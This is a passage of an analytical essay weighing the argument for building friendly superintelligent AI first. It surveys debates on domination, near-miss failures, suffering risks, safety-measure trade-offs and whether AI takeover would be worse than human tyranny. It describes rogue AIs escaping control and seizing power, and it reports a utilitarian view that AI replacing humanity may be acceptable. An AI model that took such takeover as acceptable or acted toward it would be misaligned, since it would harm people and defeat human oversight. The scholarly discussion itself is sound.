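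*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) uses a comparison with central banks to help explain why a formal right of appeal is not enough. Central banks can be independent without dominating people partly because legislators can change their mandates, and sometimes do. A superintelligence would dominate people because of the gap in ability, so reforming the institution around it would not remove the problem. Pettit did not design his theory to explain how people could contest the decisions of something that far outperforms them.

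Suppose an AI were certain never to want to act against people. Sparrow concedes that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He replies that if the AI could still "eat" people should it ever want to, they would depend on its not wanting to. Freedom would be safe only if the AI could not act against people's interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits would really be an agent. If its desires could never change, any mistakes in its idea of people's interests would also be permanent.

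This answer concedes more than Sparrow's title suggests. If a design that ruled out the wrong desires would preserve freedom, his objection to this AI is mainly that nobody could build it. His argument about the danger of permanent mistakes is stronger. An AI that can never act against people's interests may still have its own view of what those interests are, and people who disagreed would have no way to make it take their objections into account.

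Sparrow blames the neglect of this problem partly on the popularity of negative liberty, the idea that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. Its best-known statement is by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes modern republican theory as a response to Berlin, and cites Ian Carter among the philosophers who still prefer to define freedom as non-interference. Someone who agrees with Carter could say that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so you are free to go for a walk if there is almost no chance that anyone will stop you. A republican will answer that a slave is not free even if the owner is reliably kind.

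Domination might also change how people behave. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. Even those who did not fear it would know they survived only because it let them. He concludes that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it, and he calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction.

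### A good reason to accept a master

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) is a direct reply to Sparrow in the same journal. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but asks whether that would be so bad. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would also dominate people, since they could neither overthrow God nor be God's equals. Anyone who would be glad for God to exist must therefore reject some step in Sparrow's argument.

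Luck also rejects the suggestion that a being with fixed desires could not be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we don't consider them lesser agents because of it.

Luck's main argument compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich, and luxury slowly corrupts people until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other it can, and stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though only in that one does the AI dominate people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while still allowing a well-motivated power to stop them when that is right. Parents have this kind of power over children, and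 removing it completely would leave children worse off.

The example of the aliens shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing worth having. The comparison with parents helps Luck's case less. Children grow up and leave home, and in the meantime the law can protect them from cruel parents. People under a superintelligence might never outgrow it, and would have nobody else to appeal to. Luck acknowledges that adults differ from children, and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. Even if it were, people would need a way to know that.

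### The robot babysitter

Two essays published in *The New Atlantis*, an American magazine about technology and society, argue that they would have no such way. The essays are about the Friendly AI of 2001, which does what people ask and avoids causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of a person's environment.

In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman imagine a busy couple who leave their young children with a friendly robot. A child asks for ice cream. Ice cream causes none of the harms on the robot's list, so the robot should apparently say yes. But it knows that too much fat and sugar is bad for children, and so is too little fat. Perhaps the child has already eaten dinner, or is very sad and nothing else will cheer him up. If he starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to stop him and how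 much force to use. To guarantee his wellbeing, it would first have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and law. Climbing a tree would be even harder to judge, because physical risk may be an important part of growing up.

In a more serious case, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone, and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. The right choice might depend on whether the gunman is a police officer, or whether the intended victim is a mad scientist who has found a cure for cancer and told nobody. More computing power would help the robot predict what would happen next, but Keiper and Schulman object that the robot still would not know how much each outcome is worth, which is what moral disagreements are usually about.

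Human babysitters make decisions about ice cream every day without a complete science of nutrition. A robot that did as well as a sensible babysitter would be good enough for most parents. The objection is more serious for an AI in charge of the solar system, because parents can replace a babysitter whose judgement they dislike, and a babysitter's mistakes affect only one family.

Coherent extrapolated volition partly answers Keiper and Schulman's objection, since the AI would take its values from people and hold back where they disagree. This works when there is time to wait, but an AI that holds back when a man is about to pull a trigger is also making a choice.

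An AI might avoid these difficulties by being a better moral judge than any human. Charles Rubin, in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), asks how anyone would know that it was. An AI that always agreed with people would be no wiser than they are, but if it disagreed, they could not tell whether it was mistaken or had understood something they had not. An act that looked cruel might be "tough love". The AI could show its reasoning, but a person might need several lifetimes to follow it, and might still not accept the conclusion. People would be to the AI as children are to an adult. Rubin finds it ironic that thinkers who reject trust in God's benevolence should need so much faith in a machine's.

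Yudkowsky's expectations make this difficulty worse. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. A Last Judge who was horrified by the predicted outcome would therefore learn little from that reaction. Yudkowsky also guessed that an AI that displayed its reasoning would harm people by discouraging them from working out their own philosophy, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". That might protect people's independence, but they would have less of the AI's reasoning to check.

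People can check some judgements that they could not have made themselves. A mathematician can often verify a proof that he could never have found, and people sometimes recognise a moral argument as right once they have heard it. An AI could act only on conclusions that people readily accept when it explains them. People would then need less faith in the AI, but they would lose much of the wisdom that made it attractive. They would still need some faith, because a superintelligence might be able to make bad arguments convincing too.

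Rubin also worries that, even if the AI's judgement were perfect, the better moral machines work, the more people will depend on them and the less responsibility they will take. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a factory director plans to free people from all work so that they can live only to perfect themselves, but they become idle and stop having children. Rubin does not claim that real people would necessarily end up this way. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid something similar by having the AI set a few simple background rules that people could learn and use, and leave the details of their lives to them. How much responsibility people kept would then depend on how much the AI left for them to do.

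### Pleasant but far from the best

A future could also fall short without anyone in it noticing. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes Bostrom's 2003 warning about a "false utopia", a future that people might judge desirable even though it had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Two essays from the research organisation Forethought develop the related worry that a future can keep everything people now think essential and still miss most of what was possible.

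Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who may do almost anything that does not harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. A benevolent AI such as a Sysop might provide something similar. But they argue that such a future could have only a small fraction of the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

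One reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. The future may contain vast numbers of digital minds, and people may treat them as property. If people instead give them full voting rights, the digital minds may soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People may fill the future with simple machines that feel bliss when friendship, knowledge and achievement are what matter, or they may make the opposite mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who do not say which answers are right, worry that often no choice would be safe on every reasonable moral view.

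A single mistake could be very costly if the value of the future is more like a product than a sum. Suppose that it depends on five things, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but the product is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

If the five scores are random and independent, the expected product is only about 0.03.

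In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares two ways of improving the world's prospects. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. He says these figures are close to his own views.

Making survival certain: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 gained

Making a surviving future as good as possible: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 gained

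The second gain is 36 times as large, but MacAskill is less sure that anyone knows how to achieve it, so he ranks the two kinds of work as comparable in priority.

The low figure of 10% is disputable. It fits best with views on which value grows in proportion to the resources used well, so that a paradise in one solar system is worth almost nothing compared with a flourishing universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine views that cap value, and find that most of these are hard to satisfy too, often because they are very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. But they define value by which gambles are worth taking. On that definition, they say, one should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble, which is some evidence that they do not value the future in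 this way.

For the build-first argument, the important consequence is that two successful projects may produce futures of very different value. In the earlier example, the careful project's own success contributed 0.10 to the value of joining, and its rivals' success contributed 0.12. If the careful project's good future is worth *v* times as much as a rival's, joining is worth

0.10*v* + 0.12

and staying out is worth 0.20. The two are equal when *v* is 0.8. A project that was very good at preventing extinction but a little worse than its rivals at choosing what to do afterwards could lose its whole advantage. If its future were twice as good as theirs, joining would be worth 0.32, and the case for it would be much stronger.

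MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia" rather than any particular utopia. Viatopia is a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Yudkowsky likewise wanted his first AI to work out what should come next, but the AI would at first do this by predicting what people would conclude if they reflected, rather than leaving the reflection to society.

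### Dominated or dead

The simplest defence of a flawed friendly future is that extinction is worse. After saying that he did not want to hand humanity's destiny to an external god, Yudkowsky added in brackets, "But better that than being dead." Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should see this as a threat, not a promise.

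How far the defence works depends on what else people could choose. Let a good future without advanced AI be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future under a friendly AI *d*. Suppose that the loss of freedom halves the value of a friendly future, so that *d* is 0.5. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the options are then worth:

Joining: 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11

Staying out: 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

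Nobody building: 0.60

A rival's superintelligence would dominate people as well, so the objection leaves the order of the first two options unchanged. As long as life under a friendly AI is better than extinction, someone who accepts everything Sparrow says about freedom can still prefer the careful project to a careless one. (If some failures would be worse than extinction, the comparison becomes more complicated.)

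The loss of freedom matters a great deal when building a friendly AI is compared with not building one. With *d* at 0.5, even a friendly AI certain to work would be worth only 0.50, less than the 0.60 from leaving advanced AI alone. "Better than being dead" is therefore a reason to build only if leaving advanced AI alone isn't an option. Sparrow scorns the idea that whatever can be invented will be, and notes that nobody worries about genetically modified superintelligent tapirs.

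An advocate could avoid relying on inevitability by claiming that *d* is much greater than 1. If apotheosis were worth more than about 2.7 times as much as a good future without AI, a 22% chance of apotheosis would be better than a 60% chance of the good future without AI. But the advocate would then have to argue that the promised future would be that good, not just better than death, despite the loss of freedom and the difficulty of judging what the AI did.

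Luck compares building a friendly AI to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that ended with everyone released after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board whatever the odds. In a footnote, Luck assumes that the other options are not worse. That assumption may well be wrong if reckless developers are already building an AI of their own.

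## Whether a failed friendly AI could be worse than a careless one

The base example scores every catastrophe as 0, as if nothing could be worse than everyone dying. It also assumes that a careful project's failure is no worse than a careless one's. People who care mainly about preventing suffering doubt both assumptions. An AI with no interest in people will probably kill them. An AI whose makers taught it to care about people, but got the details slightly wrong, may keep huge numbers of them alive in terrible conditions. The build-first argument ranks friendly AI above careless AI and careless AI above malevolent AI, but it is unclear where such a failure belongs in that ranking.

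### Near misses

A near miss is an AI aimed at human values that gets them slightly wrong, with results that may be worse than extinction. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik illustrates this with two invented cases. In "SignFlip", developers give an AI a perfect description of everything humanity values and tell it to bring about as much of that as possible. A cosmic ray then flips a plus sign to a minus sign in its memory. The AI now brings about as little as possible of what people value, which is a worse goal than that of an AI built only to make paperclips. The result is worse the more accurate the description is.

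Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. Computer memory can correct errors from cosmic rays, and independent teams could write separate descriptions and compare them. But people make sign errors too. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that told Podesta to change his password. Charles Delavan replied that the email was "legitimate". He had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

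In Tomasik's other case, "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This would cause much less suffering than SignFlip, because the AI would not be trying to cause any. But this failure is easier to imagine, since it needs only an ordinary mistake, such as saving computing power by simulating people in too little detail.

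The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody works on an AI's aims, because those aims will be nowhere near human values, and it is zero if the work is perfect. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of either 0% or 100%. More alignment research makes a near miss less likely only if the world is already past the peak, and nobody knows whether it is. More care could therefore raise the chance of a good outcome, as the build-first argument requires, but also the chance of the worst one.

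Because of the same worry, Yudkowsky advises developers in *Hyperexistential separation* (2017) to stay far away from any design whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximises humanity's true values is close in design to one that minimises them, so he would not write those values into an early AI unless he was sure it would follow them correctly. This is awkward for his earlier proposal that an AI work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, since such an AI would presumably end up containing something very like a description of those values.

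### Tomasik's estimates

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik argues that a careless AI might not end suffering, even if it killed everything that can now suffer. He compares a "rogue" AI, which has escaped human control and does not share human values, with a "human-inspired" AI, which people control or which pursues broadly human aims. The rogue AI would still need robots, virtual scientists and detailed simulations of brains and ecosystems, and some of these might feel pain. He made up numbers, in arbitrary units, for how much suffering each AI would cause.

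| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and programs that suffer while working for the AI | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that people would consider crazy | −10 | |
| Wild animals and simulations of nature | | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
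| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe bigger | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Human empathy makes the experiments in the right-hand column less painful. But people want many more conscious simulations than a typical rogue AI would, and some might be horrific, such as violent video games whose monsters really feel their wounds. Others might contain suffering that nobody thought about, such as that of insects caught by spiders on the ceiling at a simulated party.

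Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars", and the totals are too close to support a ranking. If the simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would come out slightly better. The figures for making the universe bigger depend on physics that may not exist, and without them the human-inspired AI scores considerably worse, at −158 against −110. The estimates still give reasons to doubt that indifference is harmless.

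Neither column includes near misses, which Tomasik discusses separately. He suspects that the danger of accidentally creating damaged human minds is greatest when developers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to keep control of it. If people were still in control, they would probably notice the problem and fix it.

He is not sure that near misses are worse overall, either. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating people in unbearable pain if that taught it something useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious beings than a friendly one. Failures like SignFlip are exceptions, because they could be so terrible that they matter most even if they are very unlikely.

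Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show how small a chance of error could make an AI that tries to prevent suffering do more expected harm than good. Suppose that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of all the suffering it could contain. The AI can remove at most that millionth, but if an error reverses its aim, it adds nearly all the rest. Any chance of reversal above one in a million would then outweigh the good that the AI could do. The same problem hardly arises for an AI that tries to create happiness. Happiness is also rare compared with what is possible, so an AI with the reversed aim would have little to destroy. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does more good than harm, at least among people who study such questions, but he is less sure that anyone should write that concern into an AI.

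These arguments leave out what a successful friendly AI could prevent. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats superintelligence as both a possible source of such suffering and a possible remedy for it. A friendly AI could stop someone from building the "hell polis" that worried Yudkowsky, while an AI that had killed everyone might have no reason to stop an alien one. Tomasik's table also counts only suffering. Someone who also values happiness must add whatever good a human-inspired AI would create on purpose. He grants that this good is a major reason many people have for doing alignment research. The amount of good would depend on whose values the AI received. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's present values could make their flaws permanent, including how little weight they give to preventing suffering.

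A more practical reply is to change how an AI fails. *Suffering focused AI safety* (Foundational Research Institute, 2016) argues for this on the grounds that avoiding a set of very bad outcomes is easier than achieving one highly specific good one. Tomasik suggests, for example, that developers who lose control of an AI should hope its goal was to minimise something, such as cancer, because it would then want less of the universe. A careful project that chose its aims with this in mind might accept a lower chance of the best outcomes to make the worst ones much less likely.

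### Counting outcomes below zero

In the base example, joining the race is worth 0.22 and staying out 0.20. Suppose now that a near miss is worth −10, with a good future still worth 1 and extinction 0. On this scale, a gamble with ten chances in eleven of a good future and one in eleven of a near miss is exactly as good as certain extinction. Some people would find −10 too mild. Suppose also that 1% of the careful project's wins are near misses, which come out of the failures that have so far counted as 0. The project has a 20% chance of winning, so the cost is

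0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.02

A one-in-500 chance that the project wins and produces a near miss is enough to cancel the whole advantage of joining.

But the calculation assumes that the rivals never have near misses, which made more sense when the alternative was a paperclip maximiser. Developers today train their AIs on human writing and reward them for appearing helpful and kind, so even a careless developer's AI may have roughly human aims. If 1% of wins are near misses, whoever wins, both options lose 0.10. Joining is then worth 0.12 and staying out 0.10, which restores the careful project's two-point advantage.

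The near-miss objection depends on the difference between the two rates. A half-hearted attempt at alignment by a rival might land closer to the peak of Tomasik's curve than a serious attempt would. If the rivals' rate were 2% and the careful project's 1%, staying out would lose 0.20 and joining 0.18, and the advantage of joining would double to 0.04. The objection to a careful project is strong if its rivals don't try to align their AIs, but much weaker if they try and do it badly.

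### The doomed climber

Safety work might also do harm by delaying a failure until it is worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine that you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her get higher but will not stop her from falling. You should refuse, because she will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls from higher up.

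Their argument against AI safety measures has the same structure, with four premises:

1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will happen.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: if we take safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Common Decency: we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

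The three philosophers' argument implies that we should not take the safety measures. They use "failure" to mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They are not arguing against all precautions. An AI company that prevents small accidents can go on to build something more powerful, whereas sterilising a scalpel does not make later scalpels more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three kinds. Optimism rejects Certain Failure, Mitigation rejects Getting Worse, and Holism, they say, rejects Comparison.

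An optimist thinks safety can improve faster than danger grows. This can work even if AI is never perfectly safe. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that AI never fails is about 81%. If the yearly chance of failure stays at 10%, AI is certain to fail eventually.

The paper gives three reasons why the risk will not keep falling. Safety measures depend on people and equipment whose reliability has a limit ("Bottlenecking"). Getting close to perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage requires no precision ("Perfection Barrier"). If AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay roughly level, but sooner or later the power to harm will be greater by chance ("Equilibrium Fluctuation"). The paper compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where disaster can happen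 on a single bad day even if Superman is ahead nearly all the time.

These are good reasons to expect failures, but not to be certain of a catastrophic one. A limit on reliability might leave a risk of 0.1% a year, in which case the first failure would take about a thousand years on average. And if there is only one dangerous transition, as Yudkowsky hoped, the risk does not build up each year. Cappelen and Hawthorne themselves no longer treat failure as certain in a paper with Simon Goldstein. *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that make them leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

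Mitigation would limit the harm from a failed friendly AI, as a net limits the harm to a climber who falls. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is harder to undo than to cause, just as it is easy to throw a rock into a pond and very hard to cancel the ripples. They admit that some measures both help prevent failure and reduce its harm. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab them if she fell.

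*Getting Worse* has another weakness, which it discusses in a footnote. Once a fall is high enough to kill, climbing higher makes it no worse. *Getting Worse* replies that the harm from AI may have no such limit, because an AI could torture people forever instead of killing them. So if an AI is already powerful enough to kill everyone, the argument against making it safer depends on outcomes worse than extinction.

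The best case for Holism concerns a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first disaster will be the attack on the town, which is fifteen times as deadly, but you will have saved 2,000 lives. This is a counterexample to Getting Worse, because the first disaster is bigger but the world is better. It doesn't challenge Comparison, though the paper presents Holism as an attack on that claim, because protecting the village does make the first disaster bigger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that with AI, nobody can be sure that the disasters are independent. A small early accident might lead people to prevent a large one, and *AI Survival Stories* suggests using accidents to win support for a ban. But an AI that seems safe may attract money that brings the final catastrophe closer.

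Giving up Certain Failure does not by itself justify handing the climber the chalk. Suppose a low fall has a value of -1, a fatal fall -100, and reaching the top 0, because she only avoids injury. The chalk is then worth giving only if it gives her more than a 99% chance of reaching the top. If reaching the top is instead worth 100 to her, a chance of about 50% is enough.

A careful AI project differs from the climber because other developers are building powerful AI too. A reply to Cappelen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong points out that these developers are rushing ahead without a promising way to align their AIs. If they will build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe with or without safety measures, forgoing those measures does not make a failure less severe, and Comparison is false. Another reply says that the main safety proposal today is to pause or halt development. That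 would limit how powerful AI becomes, so Comparison is false of that proposal as well. The argument works best against safety measures that persuade the public, customers or investors to support more powerful AI than they otherwise would. A careful project that funds its research by selling AI has reason to take this version of the argument seriously.

### A civilisation without people

A carelessly built AI might also be less bad than the build-first argument supposes. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. Tomasik imagines a rogue AI with virtual scientists who study physics, prove beautiful theorems and plan the settlement of the galaxy. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that an agent with much broader intelligence than ours was conscious in a way that matters morally.

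Some utilitarians conclude that human extinction through AI would be more like one generation replacing another than like an asteroid strike. They think what matters in the long run is how well conscious beings live, whatever those beings are made of. In their view, insisting that the beings be human is speciesism, a preference for one's own species that is no better justified than a preference for one's own nation. They accept that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but they would weigh that harm against the diseases that advanced AI might cure for those people, and they do not see it as the loss of all future value.

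To see what this does to the build-first argument, let an AI civilisation be worth *c*, where the base example assumed 0.

Joining: 0.22 + 0.78*c*

Staying out: 0.20 + 0.80*c*

The advantage of joining is 0.02 × (1 − *c*). If an AI civilisation is half as good as a human one, the advantage falls from two points to one. It disappears if the two are equally good and becomes a disadvantage if the AI civilisation is better. As long as *c* is below 1, the careful project should still join, though it has less reason to make sacrifices to win.

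The effect on the case for halting AI is much larger. The earlier comparison gave humanity a 60% chance of a good future without advanced AI. Joining beats that if *c* is above about 0.49, and even leaving AI to careless developers beats it if *c* is above 0.5. Someone who thinks AIs would be worthy successors has little reason to delay AI for the sake of the distant future or to mind who builds it.

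There are several reasons to put *c* well below 1. The AIs might not be conscious. Tomasik quotes Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might not need consciousness, because it would have mastered nearly everything and could work like an experienced driver on a familiar road. He doubts part of her reasoning but agrees that most of a paperclip maximiser's factories might run on simple, repetitive processes with few minds in them. Or the AIs might be conscious but care about nothing that people would recognise as worthwhile. A person can also value humanity the way people value their families, without claiming that an impartial observer would agree.

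Defenders of AI civilisations reply that nobody knows what such a civilisation would be like, so it could as easily be better than ours as worse. But under complete uncertainty, *c* is an average over everything the AIs might do, including the painful experiments in Tomasik's table, and that average need not be 1. If there were a one in eleven chance that their civilisation was worth −10, and a ten in eleven chance that it was as good as a human one, *c* would be 0 again.

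### Malevolent people with obedient machines

The build-first argument ranks malevolent AI as the worst outcome, and history gives some support for this. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they strongly show the traits psychologists group as the "Dark Tetrad": manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to Albert Speer he repeatedly watched a film of the hangings. Such people often crave power and are good at getting it. With an AI that obeyed him and technology that kept him alive, a dictator like this could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty.

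Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice cruel traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that unstable politics or extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broad risks such as war and extremism "fairly weak". Screening candidates for power would also be difficult, since the most dangerous people have the self-control to hide what they are like.

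A ruler who is not a sadist may still want endless suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, chose "forever" again when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was between 19% and 25%. The national samples must have been fairly small, and agreeing with a survey question is very different from creating a hell, but a ruler with a superintelligent AI would not need many people to agree.

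*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. A commenter on the essay blames unequal power instead, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, and argues that power should be spread out because any powerful agent's values may change. On this view, it is dangerous for anyone to win the race to build AI, including the careful project. The reply to the commenter is that conquerors who only want an empire have no reason to torture anyone forever, and that wars are more likely between equals. If that is right, it matters a great deal who wins.

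It is still disputed whether a human tyrant would be worse than an AI that had seized power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that the human would be worse. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour. An AI that seized power would be a failure of that training, and so probably worse than the average AI, but a person who seized power would also be worse than the average person. People are also more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge. However, Davidson notes that future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and might then use the future for something with almost no human value. A LessWrong commenter on the piece recalls that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk often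 discussed the question, and that several who considered it concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

If a malevolent winner is worth −10, small changes in its probability matter as much as near misses do. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of such a winner when the careful project stays out and a 0.5% chance when it joins. The gain is

0.005 × 10 = 0.05

which is more than twice the original advantage of joining, and more than enough to pay for the near misses. But it is generous to assume that joining would halve the risk. If the careful project has a 20% chance of winning and takes its wins equally from all its rivals, the chance of a malevolent winner falls only from 1% to 0.8%. The gain is then 0.02, which exactly cancels the cost of near misses at a rate of 1%. To do better, the project would have to beat malevolent rivals in particular, or use its lead to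 stop them.

The project might also help malevolent developers. A dictator who builds a careless AI will probably die with everyone else, which counts as 0. To rule forever, he needs an AI that does what he wants, and much of a careful project's work is making AIs do what their owners want. If he steals its methods, or reads about them in its published papers, the result may be permanent tyranny instead of extinction. An increase in his chances from 1% to 1.2% would lower the expected value by 0.02 and cancel the original advantage of joining. If his rule were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the same increase would lower it by 2, twice the value of the good future that the project set out to create.

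## Whether someone will build it anyway

Every comparison so far between joining the race and staying out has assumed that there is a race. If nobody else were going to build advanced AI, a project that built it to beat careless rivals would create the danger it meant to prevent. The inevitability premise rules this out, but its defenders have often treated several claims as one, and some are much more plausible than others.

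### No "we" to give it up

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* urging people to give up technologies that might destroy them. Yudkowsky answered him in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky objected that no such "we" exists. If humanity were united enough to decide not to develop AI, it could much more easily decide to end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the policy, then smaller factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. Eventually someone might create it by accident. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who hoped to halt the growth of computing power should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons,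 which have few or no civilian uses.

He thought cloning was different because its opponents can succeed by keeping it rare and expensive, whereas opponents of AI would have to stop anyone from developing it even once.

He also expected a failed ban to do harm. It would end open academic work on friendliness, drive AI projects out of public view and give the lead to countries or groups that cared less about safety. It would also slow AI research more than it slowed computing, so building AI would take less skill by the time it came. He therefore thought a ban made sense only if a few years' delay was worth letting a group that ignored the ban build AI first.

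Yudkowsky was nearly as skeptical of regulation. An inspector can check whether a nanotechnology device encrypts its own blueprint, but no court could tell whether an AI's programmers had fooled themselves. Legislators would probably demand something that sounded strict but that he considered unworkable, such as unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A review board of eminent scientists would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and even then it might do more harm than good by forcing its ideas on all the others.

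That condition is easier to meet than he suggested. By his own account, a single incompetent project could destroy the world, so a board that stopped only the worst project might be well worth the trouble it caused the others. A law can also limit how fast companies proceed, or require outside tests, without defining what makes an AI friendly.

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still expected a restrictive treaty to be hard to enforce. But they listed methods of international cooperation among the subjects worth researching, so they had not ruled out agreement between countries.

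### Eventually, soon, and whatever one developer does

People who say AI is inevitable may mean that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that nothing would change if one developer chose not to build it.

Falling computing prices are mainly a reason to expect that someone will build AI eventually. Suppose that training a dangerous AI costs $10 billion today and that the price halves every two years. After twenty years it would cost about $10 million, which a small company could afford. A treaty that restrained only the biggest spenders would be failing by then, but it would have given safety researchers up to twenty years to work. If the price halved every year, they would have up to ten. A developer who was sure only that AI would arrive within a century would have no reason to hurry.

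If AI is coming soon, the careful project has more reason to act, because rivals may finish before anyone has made AI safe. But each capable developer who joins because they believe AI is coming soon may make it arrive a little sooner.

If abstaining literally changed nothing, joining would change nothing either, and the build-first argument would fail. Defenders presumably mean that other developers would continue at about the same speed without the careful project, but that the project could still affect who wins and how safe the winning AI is. Even this weaker claim applies only to a developer who stays out quietly, and the same founders might instead spend their money and reputation on trying to stop everyone.

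The build-first argument therefore works only if dangerous AI is on course to arrive before safety research is ready for it, and if nothing else the careful project could do has a good enough chance of changing that.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, and he says Anthropic would stop if it ever lost its belief that it is possible to build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that where many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters as well as whether they do.

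Yet Amodei also wants laws to slow development. If governments can do that, they can at least partly control when the technology arrives. He could consistently hold that they can delay it by months but not decades, though he would then need to explain where the limit lies.

### Technologies people held back

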